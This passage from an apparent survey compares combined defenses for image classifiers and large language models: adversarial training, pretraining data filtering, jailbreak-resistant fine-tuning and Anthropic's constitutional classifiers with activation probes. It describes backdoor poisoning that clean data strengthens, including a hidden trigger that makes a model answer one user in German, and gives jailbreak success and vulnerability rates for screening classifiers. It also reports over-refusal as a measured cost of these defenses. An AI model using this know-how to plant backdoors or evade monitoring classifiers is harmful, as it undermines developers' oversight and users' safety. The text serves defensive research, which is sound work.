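Defenders also combine defenses against the same attack, hoping that one will catch what another misses. If two detectors each catch 90% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 99%. That calculation doesn't hold against an adaptive attacker, who searches for an input that gets past both. *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong* made this point in 2017.

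Weng and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 include two added defenses. One limits how quickly the model's output can change, and the other adds layers that remove noise from the network's internal features.

| Added defense | Robust accuracy without adversarial training | Robust accuracy with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 48.9% |
| Limit on output changes | 0% | 48.5% |
| Denoising layers | 0% | 49.0% |

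Neither added defense made a real difference. In Landseer, however, adding MagNet to adversarial training raised robust accuracy by more than 5%. Carlini and Wagner had broken MagNet in 2017, so this result should be tested against an attacker who knows MagNet is in use. Sharma and colleagues describe robust accuracy as accuracy on a dataset of adversarial examples, and they don't mention an attack designed for the combined system. If they made the examples for the classifier alone, MagNet may only have disrupted an attack that wasn't designed to evade it. In the five-defense combination described earlier, adding MagNet lowered robust accuracy.

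A stronger attack might even reverse the gain, as it did when Zhou and colleagues put separately trained preprocessors in front of an adversarially trained classifier.

Diffusion purification has a better chance of helping a robust classifier. Liu and Wei found that it weakens the attacker's change, and an adversarially trained classifier might tolerate what remains. But the classifier would also have to handle the purifier's own random changes, so the two defenses' robust accuracies can't simply be added together.

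### What a fair test has to attack

In a fair test, the evaluator attacks the finished combination, including any preprocessor. If the defender prunes an adversarially trained model, the evaluator has to generate new adversarial examples against the pruned model, because those made for the earlier version may no longer be the most damaging.

The poisoning attack needs the same care, with the trigger and labels chosen with both defenses in mind. For example, Gao and colleagues' results suggest using a small checkerboard trigger on correctly labeled pictures against adversarial training with L∞ attacks. A test that used only the blended-picture trigger would make this defense look excellent.

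Evaluations should measure clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success on the same model. Otherwise a defender could report the robust accuracy of one version and the backdoor repair of another, even if no single model has both. Evaluations should also test the single-defense models used for comparison against equally strong attacks and over several training runs.

Sharma and colleagues assume that combining threats creates no new kinds of attack. This assumption is risky because an attacker can plant a backdoor during training, then later add both its trigger and an adversarial change to the same picture. Even if a repair leaves the backdoor too weak to change the label by itself, and adversarial training stops small changes from doing so, the trigger and the adversarial change together might still push the picture across the decision boundary. Separate tests of evasion and poisoning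 would miss this.

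## The same stages in large language models

The defenses described so far protect classifiers, which choose a label from a short list. A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and developers train it in several phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In fine-tuning, it learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

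"Before training" is ambiguous for large language models. A filter on the fine-tuning data acts before fine-tuning but after pretraining. Language-model researchers also use "post-training" for the fine-tuning that follows pretraining, while the weights are still changing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), for example, lists a form of adversarial training among its post-training safeguards, though it would count as a during-training defense for an image classifier. Avoiding this confusion requires specifying which training run a stage refers to.

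### What replaces the budget and clean accuracy

The counterpart of evasion is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a harmful answer the model would otherwise refuse. A small perturbation budget makes it likely that an altered picture still shows the same object. Text has no agreed budget, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request and rewriting every word can preserve it. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, explain that researchers instead define safety by the model's output, which should not be harmful whatever the prompt.

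Papers on jailbreak defenses report the share of harmful requests for which a given set of attacks gets a harmful answer. They usually call this the attack success rate, but "jailbreak success rate" avoids confusion with the backdoor metric of the same name. Testing with weak attacks makes a defense look better than it is, as it does with images. A guarantee like the one from randomized smoothing would need a measure of distance between prompts.

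Instead of clean accuracy, evaluators measure how well the model does on ordinary tasks and how often it refuses harmless requests. The second measure is necessary because a model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer.

### Filtering pretraining text

O'Brien and colleagues filtered pretraining text to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. This isn't a defense against poisoning in the usual sense, since no attacker planted the text. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens and tested them with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The filter works as follows:

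1. A language model extracts technical terms from papers on the unwanted topics to make a blocklist.
2. The filter keeps every document with fewer than two of these terms, which is about 92% of the pretraining documents.
3. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those that it scores as relevant to the unwanted topics.

A stricter version skips the third step and removes everything the blocklist flags. The table gives accuracy in percent. Each biology question has four possible answers, so random guessing gets 25%.

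| Filter | Unwanted biology, options shown | Unwanted biology, answers scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 56.05 |
| Blocklist only | 35.37 | 24.44 | 55.53 |
| Blocklist and classifier | 35.25 | 25.74 | 57.37 |

When the model can't compare the options, filtering reduces its accuracy to about chance. With the options shown, accuracy stays ten points above chance, which could reflect remaining knowledge or skill at eliminating wrong answers. General scores barely drop. Each row represents a single model, so the small gain in the last row may be random variation.

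Building and running the two-step filter took 0.83% as much compute as training the model. About half of that went into generating examples to train the filter, and running it took about 0.25%. The filter examines only the data, so the defender doesn't have to train the main model twice, as the spectral signatures detector for images requires. But changing the filter later requires repeating pretraining.

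The filtered models also kept their protection through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens from the removed subject, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards added by fine-tuning had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this still isn't a very large amount of training.

### Clean data that strengthens poison

A filter usually judges each document by itself, but a training example's effect can depend on the rest of the data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled them all 7. They then fine-tuned a small network on these and 2,000 correctly labeled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on test pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network answered 7 9.8% of the time. After they added 9,000 clean pictures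 of 0 to 4 to the training data, the rate rose to 60.5%.

In the poisoned pictures, the patch always appears with the shapes 0 to 4, so the network can link the label 7 to either the patch or the shapes. Clean pictures of the same digits show that the shapes don't predict a 7, which leaves only the patch as a predictor. Adding 9,000 pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate to 6.2%. The patch almost always worked on the digits 0 to 4, with or without the clean data, so the clean data extended a backdoor that already existed.

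The same team found no sign of a backdoor in a language model until they added clean data to the fine-tuning set. A copy of the model, instructed to answer in German, wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a model fine-tuned on them alone never answered Michael in German. When the fine-tuning set also included 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

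Clarke and colleagues describe the effect with a simple formula for the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and a and c are constants. The number q is 1 if the clean examples involve the same task as the poisoned ones and 0 if they are unrelated. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. If the clean data is unrelated, L stays at 0.03. The constants are illustrative, so the rough match with the German experiment is weak evidence for the formula. The formula also doesn't explain why enough poison worked without clean data in another language model.

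A defender who tests outside data by training a model on that data alone could therefore miss a backdoor that appears once the data is added to the main dataset. This is consistent with repairs that fine-tune a backdoored model on clean data, because those use the clean data after the model has learned the backdoor. Clarke and colleagues used small models and didn't test pretraining, so the effect may differ at larger scales.

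*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) and earlier work report that content filters can also miss training data that looks harmless but causes harmful behavior. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) warns that checking examples one at a time may not be enough. Testing the trained model can help, since the misbehavior studied in *Knowingly Wrong* was broad enough for standard benchmarks to detect.

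### Adversarial training against harmful requests

Adversarial training for language models has the same min-max form as for images. But an attack can't change a word by a small amount, and trying many different words at every training step is slow. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) describes newer methods that save compute by changing the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Latent adversarial training changes the activations in later layers instead.

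Hu and colleagues use this quantity for the attack:

log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(refusal | x + δ)

Here x is the embedded prompt and δ is the change to it. The attack searches for a δ that raises the difference, and the weight update then lowers it. A second term in the loss penalizes changes to the model's answers to ordinary prompts. Hu and colleagues limit the number of attack steps but not the size of δ.

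They also suspected that existing training sets cover too few ways of making a harmful request, so they used a generative model to write 1,600 varied prompts. The table shows results, in percent, for the open model Llama 3 8B. A jailbreak counts as successful if any of five attacks works. XSTest detects needless refusals by measuring how often a model complies with requests, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

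| Training | Jailbreak success | XSTest compliance | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| Embedding attacks | 88 | 46.4 | 63.7 |
| Latent adversarial training | 94 | 44.4 | 61.9 |
| Varied prompts only | 88 | 53.6 | 64.4 |
| Varied prompts and embedding attacks | 36 | 46.4 | 63.9 |

Extra data helps adversarial training far more than it helps by itself, as with CutMix and generated pictures. However, the model refuses more requests. Its compliance on XSTest falls by about 20 points while its general knowledge hardly changes, so a developer who reported only MMLU would miss most of the damage.

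The drop from 88% to 36% comes almost entirely from one of the five attacks, which uses the same generation method as the training prompts. On the other four, adding the varied prompts changed the jailbreak success rate by at most five points. The combined method may therefore work less well against attacks that don't resemble its training data.

*Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) applied latent adversarial training to fewer than 100 statements about personality traits, with no harmful examples. It reports jailbreak success rates comparable to those of methods trained on more than 150,000 examples. The small training set is surprising because robust image classifiers need more data than ordinary ones.

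A model also has to be able to stop if it has already begun a harmful answer. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, train for this by letting the model write an answer to an attacked request. At each token, they compare its probabilities p with the probabilities q from a frozen copy that received the original request, and train the model to reduce

Σ p · log(p/q)

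Suppose the model gives a probability of 80% to a token that continues the harmful answer and 20% to one that begins a refusal, while the copy gives them 1% and 99%. The sum is about 3.2. If training moves the model to 5% and 95%, the sum falls to 0.04. TRADES also compares outputs on clean and attacked inputs, but for a single label rather than at every token of an answer. On two models, jailbreaks succeeded less often with this method than with Hu and colleagues' method, and accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell little, but the models still refused too many harmless requests.

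The same rule for compute applies, but to a much smaller training run. O'Brien and colleagues used four attack steps per update in latent adversarial training, so each update takes about five times as much compute by a simple count. If fine-tuning normally takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, the attack steps add only about 4% to the total.

### Input and output classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, screens conversations with separate classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how to train them from a constitution, a written list of permitted and restricted content. The constitution might permit explanations of high-school chemistry but restrict advice on acquiring dangerous chemicals. A language model uses these rules to generate training examples, which the developers translate and paraphrase to add variety. One classifier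 checks prompts, and another checks the answer token by token and can stop it partway through.

An early version was very hard to jailbreak but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The improved version reduced jailbreak success in automated tests from 86% to under 5%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to answer queries by 23.7%.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier that evaluates the prompt and answer together. This made the system more robust but required more compute. They then added a linear probe as a first check. It needs little compute because it calculates a weighted sum of activations that the guarded model already produces. Only the exchanges that the probe flags, about 5.5% of traffic, go on to a larger classifier, and the final score combines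 both results. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because the probe doesn't refuse anything itself. Fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges it flagged led to a refusal.

| System | Added compute, relative to the older system | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 test attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
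| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1% compute, far less per query than diffusion purification. The probe needs access to the model's activations, so someone who can reach the model only over the internet can't add one.

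The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the first figure comes from an earlier experiment with 5,000 conversations and a different set of rules. In the table, which compares the systems more directly, refusals fell by only about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. These figures also include any harmful requests the systems correctly refused.

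The evidence that the final system is more robust than the exchange classifier is also weak. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with the 1.75 expected at the exchange classifier's rate. That difference could easily be chance.

### Filtering combined with a later defense

O'Brien and colleagues also combined their filter with circuit breaking, a form of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text while preserving them on harmless text. A filtered model lacks the unwanted knowledge but can still use it if the prompt supplies it, and circuit breaking interferes with that use. Adding circuit breaking to filtered models made them more resistant to two kinds of attack but made little difference on the other tests. However, one combined attack succeeded against every model in the study.

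There seems to be no published test of Def\Con on language models. Its questions would lead to the correct prediction here, alignment, because the two defenses act at different stages and filtering doesn't rely on a weakness.

Filtering toxic text out of pretraining data can conflict with later safety fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models with filtered pretraining data were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety fine-tuning than models with unfiltered data. The studies suggest that a model may need examples of harmful behavior to learn to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to general tendencies such as toxicity, but not to precise facts that come from a small number of documents.

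Here the earlier defense removes something the later one needs. Def\Con misses this conflict because it checks only for the reverse case, where the later defense removes something the earlier one relies on.
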